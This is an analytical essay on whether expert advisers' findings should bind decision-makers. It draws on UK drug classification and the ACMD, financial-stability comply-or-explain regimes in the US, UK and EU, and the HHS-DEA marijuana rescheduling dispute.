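Ministers moved cannabis from Class B to Class C in 2004. When they later asked the council to review this, most members wanted the drug to stay in Class C. Jacqui Smith, then Home Secretary, announced in May 2008 that it would return to Class B, and the change took effect in January 2009. She pointed to stronger strains and the possible risk to young people's mental health. She also told the Commons that she had considered public perception and policing priorities, and that the government should err on the side of caution where there was doubt about a serious harm. A minister could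 accept every fact in the council's report and still take that view, because it is a judgment about which mistake would be worse.

In February 2009 the council advised moving ecstasy from Class A to Class B. Ministers refused, saying that the drug could kill unpredictably and that no dose was safe. This reason is weaker than Smith's on cannabis, because the council knew that ecstasy sometimes kills and was advising on how it compared with the other drugs in Class A.

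Khat is a leaf that people chew as a mild stimulant, in Britain mostly within Somali, Yemeni and Ethiopian communities. In January 2013 the council advised against controlling it because it found too little evidence of harm. In July the Home Secretary, Theresa May, announced that khat would become a Class C drug, and called the decision finely balanced. Other European countries had banned khat, and she feared that Britain would become a hub for smuggling it to them. The council's evidence about health had little bearing on that concern. She also disagreed with the council about the science, suggesting that it might have underestimated the harm because the data were thin.

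In March 2023 the council concluded that the harms of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, were "not commensurate" with control under the Act and proposed other measures. According to ACMD (2025), the government made it a Class C drug anyway, citing its widespread and visible use, the harm to young people and antisocial behaviour in public places. Ministers then had to ask the council how hospitals, caterers and other lawful users could still get the gas, and they accepted its proposal to put nitrous oxide in the loosest schedule of the drug regulations.

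### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, became the best-known critic of this system while chairing the council. Early in 2009 he published an article estimating that horse riding caused serious harm about once in 350 outings, compared with once in 10,000 for ecstasy. Smith reprimanded him. He discussed relative harms again in a lecture that July. *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) reported his view that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. After the lecture appeared in print in October, Alan Johnson, Smith's successor, asked Nutt to resign.

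Johnson told the Commons that he had lost confidence in Nutt, whose role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. The opposition's home affairs spokesman, Chris Grayling, called the dismissal the right decision. *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt's Resignation?* (2009), an article from the think tank Civitas, rejected the two main complaints, that Johnson had suppressed Nutt's freedom of expression and that scientists would now refuse to serve. Five members of the council did resign, according to *Warning*, an article by the lecture's publisher, the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies.

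Johnson had a point about the working relationship, since it is hard for a minister to take confidential advice from someone campaigning against the resulting policy. Williamson (2009), in *Policy advisers should not be silenced*, answered that the line between advice and policy is "spurious", because advisers exist partly to recommend a direction. The dismissal also weakens the case for ministerial control, because voters can hold a minister responsible for overruling scientists only if they know what the scientists advised and why. Advisers cannot tell them if they may not repeat their advice in public after the minister rejects it.

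The Commons Science and Technology Committee asked Johnson, Nutt and two government chief scientific advisers for written accounts, and the UK Parliament's *Home Secretary responds to MPs on sacking of Professor Nutt* (2009) announced their publication within three weeks. Johnson also met the remaining members of the council. The Independent reported that he agreed to consider their reports carefully, to write to them to explain whenever he rejected their advice on a drug's class, and to stop prejudging decisions before the advice arrived.

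The government extended these promises to all its scientific advisers in March 2010, in its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Under the principles, advisers may publish and speak to the press, provided they make clear in what capacity they are speaking, and ministers should publicly explain decisions that go against scientific advice. Advisers must respect the government's right to base decisions on more than science. A working protocol now governs dealings between the Home Secretary and the council, both on questions that ministers refer to the council and on those it takes up on its own initiative.

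Neither document changed the statute, but the Police Reform and Social Responsibility Act 2011 did. It removed the 1971 Act's requirement that the council include people with wide and recent experience of medicine, dentistry, veterinary medicine, pharmacy, the pharmaceutical industry and chemistry. Ministers wanted freedom to match the membership to new problems, while critics saw a risk that a future Home Secretary would leave out inconvenient sciences. Ministers had also newly promised to explain every rejection of the council's advice, which gave them more reason to appoint advisers who would agree with them.

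### How much advice ministers accept

Johnson defended his government's record by noting that it had accepted 20 of the council's 21 recommendations on cannabis. The one it rejected concerned the drug's class. Such a tally depends heavily on what is counted, because the council's reports mix advice on legal classification with requests for research, training and money.

In a report on its work from 2013 to 2016, the ACMD promised an appendix on government responses, to appear in 2022. Its later annual report gives the outcome of each case. Between January 2023 and April 2024 the council gave seven sets of advice on whether or how to classify drugs, and ministers accepted all but the advice on nitrous oxide. Three of the six they accepted concerned drugs that the United Nations had just listed for control, so ministers had little reason to refuse. Ministers also sometimes accepted advice against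 control. In 2024 they left two veterinary sedatives, medetomidine and detomidine, uncontrolled because the council had found no misuse of them in Britain. Medetomidine later turned up in police seizures, and the council reviewed both drugs again.

The pattern continued in 2026. The Home Office's *Government response to 3 medicines reports* records that in February ministers accepted the council's advice on five medicines. In *Further response letter from Sarah Jones MP to the ACMD* (2026), the policing minister confirmed Class B for a family of laboratory-made cannabis compounds. She wrote again in September about synthetic cathinones, stimulants that include the street drug "monkey dust". *Response letter from Sarah Jones to the ACMD* (2026) accepts the advice on classification but refuses three other recommendations, for a new fund for affected communities, regular analysis of street samples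 and money for better field tests. Jones explained that the fund would take money from existing police or health budgets and that chief constables decide what to spend on testing. The accountable-official model should produce refusals like these, because the council does not have to balance a budget.

The letter also began with an apology for its lateness. In March, *ACMD Work Programme 2026* (Wood, 2026), the new chair's letter to Jones, had listed several reports to which the council would welcome a reply. A slow minister can hold up a decision in Britain, much as a slow health department can in the American system.

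### Whether a higher class sends a signal

Every time ministers departed from the council's advice in the cases Stevens and Measham list, they imposed tighter control than it had recommended. They did the same with nitrous oxide. Stevens and Measham describe a ratchet, in which drugs move up the classes easily and rarely come down. Stevens spent six months as a policy adviser in the civil service, where he heard officials call policies "totemic" if they showed the government being tough. Civil servants learned to pick evidence that fitted the existing story. Stevens and Measham accept that caution might justify controlling an unfamiliar drug early, but they point out that it cannot explain why ministers tightened the law on cannabis and khat, which scientists already knew well.

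Ministerial control is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Marks found a similar one-way movement in the American system, where the health department can veto a proposal to control a drug. A government could also defend a consistent lean towards strictness as what its voters want, but that defence would be stronger if voters had a real choice. Grayling backed the dismissal of Nutt, and in April 2010, less than three weeks before a general election, all the main parties supported a quick ban on mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant.

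Nutt's alternative was to rank drugs by harm. In 2010 he published a study in *The Lancet* with Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips, in which a panel scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm to users and to others. Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Cannabis scored 20 and ecstasy, a Class A drug, scored 9. Ecstasy's place in Class A is hard to explain if the classes track harm, as Callaghan intended. But the panel also had to decide how much each kind of harm should count, so the scores include value judgements of the kind that ministers say belong to them.

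Ministers and their supporters most often argue that a drug's class sends a message, a claim now being tested by the case of ketamine. In January 2025 ministers asked the ACMD whether to move ketamine to Class A, after a coroner warned that leaving it in Class B would encourage people to think it safer. The Home Office (2025) promised to give the advice full consideration before deciding, as Johnson had promised in 2009. In January 2026 ACMD (2026) recommended Class B by a majority and reported "strong consensus" that reclassification alone would not have a substantial effect on use or harm.

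David Sidwick, Dorset's elected police and crime commissioner, urged ministers to overrule the council as they had on nitrous oxide. In the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' *APCC Joint Lead on Addictions and Substance Misuse expresses disappointment*, he argued that moving ketamine to Class A would influence public understanding and raise the priority of enforcement and treatment. His case has some urgency, since LBC's *Drug deaths from cocaine overtake heroin for first time* (2026) reported that death registrations in England and Wales mentioning ketamine rose from 60 in 2024 to 115 in 2025. In May, Jones was still promising a response, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ketamine* (2026), and in late November Hits Radio's *Generation K* still described ketamine as a Class B drug.

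Britain already tried one such signal in 2014, when it moved ketamine from Class C to Class B. Use went on rising, although it might have risen faster without the change. According to Parallel Parliament's *Ketamine* (2025), Jones told Parliament in November 2025 that the Home Office had not assessed how the move affected use, price or availability. *Where next for UK ketamine policy and law*, by Transform, which campaigns for drug law reform, finds no published evaluation of any earlier reclassification. The council has now asked for research on the question. Without that research, voters have little basis for judging a minister's decision by its results rather than its intentions.

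### The American default for outside advisers

Drug scheduling is an exception in American law, which generally treats outside experts much as Britain treats the ACMD. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, committees that federal agencies set up or use for outside advice are solely advisory unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. The President or a federal officer must make the decision. These rules apply to the panels of outside doctors who vote on new medicines for the FDA, so the agency can approve a drug that its panel opposed.

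This rule does not cover the health department's role in scheduling, because the department is part of the government. Under the 1972 Act, however, if a law creates an outside expert committee without specifying whether its findings are binding, the agency is free to reject them. The Act also requires balanced membership and, with some exceptions, open meetings, so the public can usually find out what the experts advised before an official rejects their advice.

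## The case for a duty to answer: financial supervision

In 2009 Alan Johnson promised to write to his drug advisers whenever he rejected their advice on a drug's class. Legislators have made a similar duty part of financial law. After the 2008 crisis, the United States, Britain and the European Union set up bodies to look across the work of existing financial regulators. A regulator that receives a recommendation from one of these bodies must follow it or explain in writing why it has not.

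Disputes over British drug classification are between scientists and politicians, but in finance both sides usually have experts. A securities regulator understands investment funds, while a council drawn from several agencies may notice that banks depend on those funds for short-term loans. If the council could command the regulator, it would write rules for an industry it does not supervise, and the regulator would have to enforce rules it thought mistaken. If the council could only advise, the regulator could ignore its advice.

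Supporters of a duty to answer think it avoids both problems. The regulator must reply by a deadline, while the danger is still current. The reply stays on record, so after a crash legislators can check who was warned and why they rejected the warning. The regulator also remains responsible for its decision and cannot claim that the council left it no choice.

Much of the council's advice is also forecasting. Nobody can check in advance whether a run on one fund would spread to the banks, the way a laboratory can check a finding about toxicity. This makes it harder to justify requiring a regulator to accept the council's view as fact. Legislators had also recently seen the harm done by credit ratings that banking rules treated as authoritative.

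### Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the crisis, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which consists largely of the regulators it advises. The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, and its other voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, which is the central bank; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment funds and stock markets; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits.

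Section 120 of the Act, which appears in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, applies when the council determines that a financial activity could spread serious problems among firms and markets. The council must consult the regulators concerned, publish its proposal for comment and take account of the cost to long-term economic growth. It may then recommend tighter standards or a ban on the activity. The regulator must either impose those standards, or similar ones that the council considers acceptable, or explain to the council in writing within 90 days why it will not. The council reports to Congress on its recommendations and on any failure to carry them out.

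A regulator that prefers its own version of a standard therefore needs the council's agreement, but one that refuses outright only has to give its reasons in a letter. Section 120 sets no test for how good those reasons must be, whereas FERC must publish specific findings before it rejects a wildlife agency's recommendation. The letter also goes to the council rather than the public, so the public record depends on what the council tells Congress.

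Congress gave the council's views different force in other decisions under the same Act. If two agencies disagree about which of them supervises a firm, the council may recommend an answer, but the agencies need not follow it or reply. If the Federal Reserve wants to restrict or break up a very large bank that gravely threatens financial stability, two-thirds of the council must approve, which in effect gives the council a veto.

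### Money market funds in 2012

The council first tried section 120 on money market funds. These funds collect cash from investors, lend it for short periods to governments, banks and companies, and have traditionally let investors withdraw at a fixed one dollar a share. If the loans lose a little value, investors who leave early still get a full dollar and those who stay bear the loss, so a rumour can start a run. In September 2008 one large fund could no longer pay the full dollar, and the run spread to other funds until the Treasury guaranteed them.

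Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, wanted new rules for money market funds but dropped them in August 2012 because three of the five commissioners would not support her (JD Supra, *Money Market Funds FSOC Proposes Reform*, 2012). Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner then proposed that the council use section 120 for the first time (Reed Smith, *FSOC and Money Market Fund Reform*, 2012). On 13 November the council voted unanimously to publish draft recommendations. *FSOC Pulls Rank and Issues Its Own Money Fund Reform Proposals* (Schwartz, 2012) lists the alternatives. Funds could let their share price float with the value of their loans, or they could keep the one-dollar price but hold a reserve against losses and temporarily hold back a small part of each investor's money. A further option combined a larger reserve with other safeguards.

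Schapiro sat on the council, so the duty to answer gave her another way to press a policy that most of her own commission opposed. Her opponents could fairly object to the heads of eight other agencies helping to settle an argument inside the SEC. Lawyers for Federated Investors (2013), a large manager of money market funds, called the council's use of section 120 arbitrary. The fund industry's trade body, the Investment Company Institute (2013), disputed that the council had met the section's conditions. The industry preferred fees or temporary limits on withdrawals in times of stress. The council had in effect rejected those measures, according to Morgan Lewis' *FSOC Turns Up the Heat on Money Market Fund Reform* (2012).

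The council never issued the recommendation in final form, so the 90 days never started and the SEC never had to explain anything. The SEC proposed its own rules in 2013 and adopted them in July 2014. The rules required a floating price for funds that lend to companies and banks on behalf of institutional investors, and also allowed the fees and temporary limits that the industry wanted.

The prospect of a formal recommendation may have prompted the SEC to act, but there are other explanations. By the time it did, its economists had finished a study that the three reluctant commissioners had requested, and it had a new chair. In March 2020 investors again pulled their money out of these funds, some apparently fearing that a fund would block withdrawals, and in 2023 the SEC abolished the temporary limits. The council's doubts about the limits look sound in retrospect, although the floating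 price it had favoured did not prevent the run either.

### A British committee that can recommend or direct

Britain gave its equivalent body, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, both powers. The committee looks for risks to the whole financial system and works through two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, supervises banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

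Under the Bank of England Act 1998, as amended in 2012, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee can make "comply or explain" recommendations to the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The regulators must then act on a recommendation as soon as reasonably practicable or tell the committee why they have not. The committee can also give them binding directions, but only with tools that the Treasury has listed in an order, such as capital requirements for particular kinds of lending. Parliament normally has to approve the order first.

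In June 2014 the committee recommended that the regulators limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15 per cent of new mortgages. The regulators complied that autumn. The following year the committee received the power to issue directions on mortgage lending, but it left the cap as a recommendation. In 2015 it did direct the PRA to set a leverage ratio, a minimum level of capital relative to a bank's total assets. In July 2025 it recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15 per cent as long as the industry as a whole stayed around that level, and the PRA promptly offered lenders a way to do so.

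These cases suggest that a recommendation can work as well as an order, but the British arrangement makes that easy. The heads of both regulators sit on the committee, so they have usually debated the matter thoroughly before they receive a recommendation. The committee could also order them to act, at least with the tools that Parliament has approved.

### European guidelines and their compliance tables

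The European Banking Authority (EBA) provides much more evidence, because it has to persuade dozens of separate authorities and publishes their answers. Its guidelines are meant to make national supervisors apply European banking law in the same way, and supervisors must make every effort to comply, according to the EBA. Once a guideline is available in all the EU's official languages, each national authority has two months to report whether it complies or intends to, and to give reasons if it does not. An authority that fails to answer counts as non-compliant, according to Better Regulation's *Reporting requirements*. The European Central Bank (ECB) has to answer too.

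The 2015 guidelines on bankers' pay cover matters such as how long a bank must defer bonuses and how much of a bonus it must pay in shares. They drew unusually many refusals. EBA's *Guidelines compliance table* (2016), as updated in April 2021, lists 18 of the 27 member states as complying, two as intending to comply and seven as not complying.

| State | What its supervisor refused | Main reason it gave |
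|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Ban on listed banks paying bonuses in instruments that track the share price | Danish law allows them |
| Germany | The same ban | EU law would probably change soon, and switching would cost banks money for little gain in safety |
| France | 19 paragraphs, including the same ban | French law differs, and parts of the guidelines go beyond the EBA's mandate |
| Italy | Four paragraphs in part, including the same ban | Other states already exempted some staff, and one rule discouraged long-term bonus plans |
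| Luxembourg | Refusal to exempt smaller firms from some rules | EU law calls for rules in proportion to a firm's size |
| Slovakia | The guidelines in general | They intrude on labour law, outside the EBA's powers |
| Sweden | Recovery of bonuses already paid, and several other points | Swedish law does not permit it |

A follow rate of two-thirds is a poor summary of this record. Germany counts as a refusal, as Slovakia does, even though Germany rejected only one prohibition in a document of more than 300 paragraphs. Some authorities that answered yes committed to less than their answer suggests. The ECB answered yes only within the limits of each country's own law, so its answer did not override the French exemptions for banks it supervises in France.

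The reasons for not complying are more informative than the totals. Sweden's supervisor could not comply on bonus recovery without a change in the law, whereas Germany's could have complied but thought it pointless. Four states refused the ban on share-linked instruments, and the EBA had said in an opinion attached to the guidelines that the underlying law should change. The EU revised the law in 2019 to allow these instruments. The four refusals put the rule's weakness on record while lawmakers were reviewing it, which is what supporters of a duty to answer hope for. If the guidelines had been binding, those states would have had to make their banks rewrite bonus schemes, then let them change back a few years later.

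However, having to explain their refusals led few supervisors to comply. National Law Review's *Seven EU Member States Opt Out of EBA Guidelines on Sound Remuneration* (2016) reported that the original table also had seven refusals. Finland later complied and Britain left the EU, but Luxembourg and Italy joined the list, and the other five were still refusing, at least in part, more than four years later. Luxembourg applied the guidelines in January 2022, according to Elvinger Hoss Prussen's *CSSF adopts EBA guidelines on sound remuneration*, but by then the EBA had revised them to fit the new law.

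Italy's case is the most troubling for the theory that publicity creates pressure to comply. The Bank of Italy had applied the cap on bonuses to asset managers within banking groups, as the guidelines required. In 2018 it relaxed the rule, explaining that other states did not apply it and that it wanted firms to compete on equal terms. A public record of refusals can therefore encourage more of them by showing which competitors do not have to follow a rule.

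The record also goes out of date. In February 2025, the EBA's table on banks' funding plans still showed that Belgium intended to comply by the end of 2020. The pay table still listed Latvia's promise to comply by June 2019 almost two years after that date. With some exceptions, the EBA's rules treat an authority that continues to state only an intention to comply as non-compliant, but applying them depends on someone noticing that the entry is out of date.

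Peer reviews, in which the EBA and national supervisors examine what authorities do, give a better idea of their conduct. A 2023 review covered how national authorities license payment companies. According to Privacy Web's *Peer review follow up report on authorisation under PSD2* (2025), the EBA later found clear improvements, but authorities still differed in how long they took and how closely they checked applicants' defences against money laundering. Applicants could therefore still gain by choosing which country to apply in.

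### Silence as consent: licensing a euro-area bank

The ECB has been responsible for licensing banks in the euro area since 2014, but national authorities still receive and examine applications, so they act as the evaluation bodies. Under Article 14 of Regulation 1024/2013, a national authority's draft decision to grant a licence is deemed adopted unless the ECB objects within a set period.

If the national authority finds that an applicant meets the conditions in national law, it sends the ECB and the applicant a draft decision proposing that the ECB grant the licence. Under the text reproduced by Better Regulation, the draft takes effect as the ECB's decision unless the ECB objects within ten working days, a period it can extend once by another ten. If the applicant does not meet the national conditions, the national authority rejects the application itself, without sending the ECB a draft.

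The draft is also a required recommendation, because the ECB cannot license a bank that the national authority has turned down. The ECB may object to a draft only if the applicant fails the conditions in EU law. It must give written reasons when it objects, but not when it agrees.

Deemed adoption protects applicants from delays like the three years that five benzodiazepines waited for an American health evaluation, but only at the ECB's stage. National law sets the national authority's own deadline. However, an overworked regulator could let a weak application through by missing a date. The ECB can reduce that risk by deciding expressly, and under its rules it should do so within the ten days. If it does not, the decision is deemed adopted. Better Regulation's *ECB decisions on applications* describes the procedure.

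The ECB uses the same device internally. Its Supervisory Board, which does the detailed work, sends complete draft decisions to the Governing Council, the ECB's main decision-making body. The Governing Council adopts them by not objecting, as *Decision (EU) 2017/933 of the European Central Bank* (2017) describes. A new bank's licence can therefore pass through two stages of approval by non-objection.

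### Which court reviews the experts' work

When one authority drafts a decision and another makes it, an unsuccessful applicant needs to know which one to sue. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in a dispute over shares in an Italian bank. Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, held about 30 per cent of the financial group Mediolanum through his company Fininvest. After he was convicted of tax fraud, Italian supervisors ruled that he no longer had the good reputation the law required and ordered Fininvest to sell its holding above 9.99 per cent. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled that order in March 2016.

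By then Mediolanum had merged into its own banking subsidiary, so Fininvest held shares in a bank directly. The Bank of Italy and the ECB treated this as a new acquisition that needed approval. The Bank of Italy proposed that the ECB oppose it, and the ECB did so in October 2016. Berlusconi and Fininvest challenged the ECB's decision in the EU courts. They also asked the Council of State to declare the Bank of Italy's proposal void, arguing that it defied the March judgment.

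According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/17* (2018), national courts review a national authority's act if it binds the EU institution and leaves it little or no discretion. If the EU institution alone makes the final decision and the national act does not bind it, only the EU courts may review the decision, and they also examine any defect in the preparatory work that could affect it. The ECB alone had the power to decide on the Mediolanum shares, so the Council of State could not review the proposal, even to enforce its own earlier judgment. The Court wanted a single review because two sets of courts might reach different conclusions about the same decision.

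This refined an older rule from *Borelli*, a case in which an Italian region's adverse opinion had blocked an application for EU farm money. Magliari explains in *Composite procedures and judicial protection* that only national judges could hear a complaint about such an opinion, and that a flaw in the opinion could not affect the validity of the EU's final decision.

Whom an applicant can sue depends on the legal force of the advice. If the advice is binding, applicants sue the evaluation body in the courts with jurisdiction over it. If it is advisory, they sue the regulator and challenge the advice as part of their case against the regulator's decision. In *Bennett*, the US Supreme Court let ranchers sue the Fish and Wildlife Service directly because its opinion, though formally advisory, settled the matter in practice. The European test would not allow a direct suit on that basis. A similar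 question, about which of two bodies had really made a decision, arose over the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular.

The test fits bank licences unevenly, because the Mediolanum case involved no deemed adoption. An applicant rejected by a national authority challenges that decision in a national court, while a draft that the ECB adopts, even by silence, becomes an ECB decision and is challenged in the EU courts. But the ECB has little discretion over the conditions in national law, so a complaint about how the national authority applied them could arguably belong in either the national or the EU courts. *The Impact of the Judgement in Case C-219/17, Berlusconi and Fininvest* notes that the ruling does not cover every scenario and proposes a wider test.

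Berlusconi's side won in 2024, when the Court of Justice annulled the ECB's decision because the ECB had "made an error of law", as Eunews reported. A single review may have avoided conflicting judgments, but it took almost eight years.

### Two recommendations before a seizure

A duty to answer lets a regulator act without the experts' support. Congress did not want that for a step as drastic as the government's seizure of a failing financial company. Section 203 of the Dodd-Frank Act, printed in govinfo's *Systemic risk determination*, requires separate recommendations from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC before the Treasury Secretary can act. Each recommendation needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the board members then serving, so an empty seat does not count against it. For a securities broker, the SEC takes the FDIC's place. For an insurer, the head of the Federal Insurance Office,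 a Treasury unit, must agree with the Federal Reserve.

The recommendation must cover how close the company is to default, what its collapse would do to the financial system, whether a private rescue is likely and why ordinary bankruptcy would not work. The Secretary then consults the President and makes findings on much the same points. The agencies' findings do not bind the Secretary, who can decline to act but cannot act without them.

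If the company's directors do not consent, the Secretary must petition a federal court for an order and present the agencies' recommendation, according to govinfo. The court considers the petition in secret and has 24 hours to rule. If it does not, the law grants the petition automatically, which is the same mechanism as deemed adoption, applied to a judge. Congress must receive an explanation within a day of the seizure, and its audit office reviews the case afterwards.

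The procedure makes it hard for a Treasury Secretary to seize a company for political reasons, and equally hard for unelected officials to commit the government to a seizure. But either agency can prevent a rescue by voting no, and nobody can override that vote by giving reasons. The Act does not require the agency to explain its vote to the Secretary.

No Secretary used section 203 in its first fifteen years, but a similar rule in older banking law was tested in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March. By Sunday evening the boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had recommended protecting all its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, and the Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, had approved after consulting the President. Requiring several consents need not be slow when all the parties fear the same outcome, but this case does not show what would happen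 if one board disagreed.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States is now planning to rely more on recommendations. The Financial Stability Oversight Council advises regulators, but it can also place an individual nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In 2013 and 2014 it did this to the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. None of these designations remains in force, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, and a court overturned MetLife's.

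In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose new guidance that would make such designations a last resort. According to The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026), the council would first work with the responsible regulators to address risky activities across a whole market. It would designate a company only if that failed, the expected benefits justified the costs, and the company had already had time to reduce the risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented this as a way to avoid singling out individual firms.

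Section 120 is the council's formal tool for addressing activities, so the plan relies more on the duty to answer. The plan might also weaken that duty, because a regulator has more reason to take a recommendation seriously if the council could otherwise place the companies concerned under Federal Reserve supervision. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reported that the proposal would make such supervision "all but impossible". Asset managers and insurers welcomed the proposal. Defenders can reply that the threat had little effect anyway, because the council has not carried it out since 2014.

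The proposal largely restores the first Trump administration's framework, which the Biden administration replaced in 2023, according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). A council of agency heads tends to change its views when the government changes, and may then have few disagreements with those agencies to put on record. In July the council was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

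European legislators have chosen direct EU supervision of some firms to tackle money laundering. For years the European Banking Authority (EBA) relied on guidelines, reviews and investigations, but national supervisors vote on its main board. In April 2019 that board rejected a proposal to find Danish and Estonian supervisors in breach of EU law over Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled huge flows of suspicious money. In October 2025 the EBA reported that national authorities had brought their methods closer to its standards, but that some still struggled to cooperate with other supervisors (A&O Shearman, *EBA publishes final report on NCAs approaches to AML/CFT supervision of banks*). The report was part of the EBA's handover to a new EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which is due to start supervising about forty high-risk financial firms directly in 2028.

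## Where a scientific finding ends: the marijuana dispute

A law that makes findings binding works only if people can tell where a finding ends and a decision begins. That line is hard to draw for marijuana, because its legal status depends on whether it has a "currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States". A drug with such a use cannot stay in Schedule I. How well marijuana relieves nausea is a scientific question, but the Controlled Substances Act does not define how strong the evidence must be, or how many doctors must rely on it, before a use counts as accepted.

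### Two tests of medical use

Campaigners petitioned in 1972 to move marijuana out of Schedule I, where Congress had put it two years earlier. The government refused, and over the next two decades the D.C. Circuit sent the case back four times, according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024). The last time, in 1991, the court objected to parts of DEA's test. One part required a substantial share of American doctors to recognise the drug's use, a condition the judges thought a Schedule I drug could never meet.

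DEA responded in 1992 with a new test. A drug would have an accepted medical use if the FDA had approved it or if it met all of five conditions:

- its chemistry is known and reproducible;
- there are adequate safety studies;
- adequate and well-controlled studies prove that it works;
- qualified experts accept it;
- scientific evidence about it is widely available.

The court upheld this test in 1994. DEA took most of it from the rules for approving new medicines, which suit pills better than plants. Kreit (2026) argues in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* that the first condition alone ruled marijuana out, because its chemistry varies widely from strain to strain. The third requires the kind of expensive trials that companies run to win FDA approval. DEA was still refusing petitions on these grounds in 2016, after HHS recommended in 2015 that marijuana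 stay in Schedule I.

In October 2022 President Biden asked both departments to review marijuana's status. During the review, HHS decided that meeting DEA's conditions should not be the only way to prove an accepted use, and it added a two-part test. The first part asks whether licensed practitioners have widespread experience of the drug's medical use under state programmes, where medical regulators recognise that use. The second asks whether there is "some credible scientific support" for at least one such use. HHS found that more than 30,000 practitioners in 43 jurisdictions could recommend marijuana, and that more than six million patients had registered. It also found some support for treating pain, nausea and loss of appetite caused by illness, but it acknowledged that no professional medical organisation recommended the drug and that one recommended against it. In August 2023 HHS advised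 moving marijuana to Schedule III.

HHS also measured abuse differently. DEA had long treated the number of people who use marijuana as a sign of its high potential for abuse, as Kreit describes, whereas HHS compared marijuana's harms with those of other drugs. Adjusted for how many people use each drug, marijuana taken alone caused 0.14 overdose deaths per 100,000 people and heroin 22.22, according to HHS figures in DEA's *Government's Post-Hearing Brief* (2026). Anyone with the data can check those rates, but whether a drug that millions take with relatively little harm has a high potential for "abuse" depends on what Congress meant by the word.

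### Three readings of "binding"

DEA objected to the two-part test, so Attorney General Merrick Garland referred the dispute to the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the executive branch. In April 2024 the Office sided with HHS on the test. Its lawyers reasoned that "accepted" ordinarily means widely used or generally approved, so DEA could not ignore how doctors used the drug or what state regulators allowed. They admitted some tension with the court decisions of 1991 and 1994, but the petitioners in those cases had offered only anecdotal reports from a number of doctors, and 38 states had since legalised medical marijuana.

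Garland also asked how far HHS's evaluation bound DEA. The Act makes HHS's recommendations binding on "scientific and medical matters" but does not specify how long they remain binding. HHS and DEA gave the Office opposite answers, and it adopted a third position.

| Reading | Before DEA proposes a rule | From the proposal to the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| HHS | Scientific and medical findings bind DEA | They still bind |
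| DEA | They bind DEA | DEA weighs them against all the other evidence |
| Office of Legal Counsel | They bind DEA | They no longer bind, but DEA must give them "significant deference" and may not assess the science afresh |

DEA had argued for an even narrower reading in two 2021 rulemakings, accepting HHS's findings as binding on only three of the Act's eight scheduling factors. The Office rejected this reading and held that scientific and medical findings are binding on all eight.

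The argument for letting the binding force lapse comes from the rules on formal hearings, which require an agency to consider the whole record and base its decision on reliable and substantial evidence. Nothing in the Act stops a participant from bringing scientific evidence to the hearing, so an agency that had to accept HHS's findings regardless would be ignoring part of the record. Before the proposal there is no hearing record, so DEA can treat the findings as binding without breaking any rule. The Office called this a close question. It added the duty of deference because Congress would have had little reason to write "binding" if DEA could start over a few weeks later.

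Marks sides with HHS. Against the whole-record argument, he argues that the drug statute's specific command narrows the general rule on hearings. He adds that the Act sets no time limit on the binding force. His reading better fits what Congress wanted in 1970, but the Office's reading addresses the carisoprodol manufacturer's complaint that a hearing is pointless if nobody may weigh new evidence.

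Marks's objection that such a lapse leaves DEA bound to nothing is a little too strong. For decades DEA turned down marijuana petitions at the early stage, and under the Office's reading it could no longer refuse to open a case by disputing HHS's pharmacology. It could still refuse by disputing accepted medical use, because the Office held that HHS's conclusion on that question does not bind DEA at any stage.

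DEA must accept HHS's reading of the pain studies when it decides whether to propose a rule, but it may reach its own view on whether the drug's medical use is "accepted". The Office gave two reasons why HHS's view on acceptance is not binding. First, the Act makes only one overall HHS recommendation binding, the recommendation not to control a drug, and has no similar provision for medical use. Second, the question is not wholly scientific or medical, because someone has to decide how much use amounts to acceptance, and that may involve little more than counting the states that allow it.

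A finding can already contain a threshold. The Office treated the existence of "some credible scientific support" as plainly a scientific matter, yet HHS had chosen the word "some". If HHS had required strong support, it might have reached the opposite finding from the same studies. An evaluation body that sets the threshold and then reports whether the evidence meets it has made part of the decision.

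Commentators disagree about who won. The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026) describes the opinion as a victory for DEA, while Balkinization's *Reading Tea Leaves on Marijuana* (2024) stresses that it repudiated DEA's position on medical use. Both are right about part of the outcome. The Justice Department's lawyers approved HHS's test and bound DEA to it, but they rejected most of HHS's claim to bind DEA itself.

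### A proposal and a treaty

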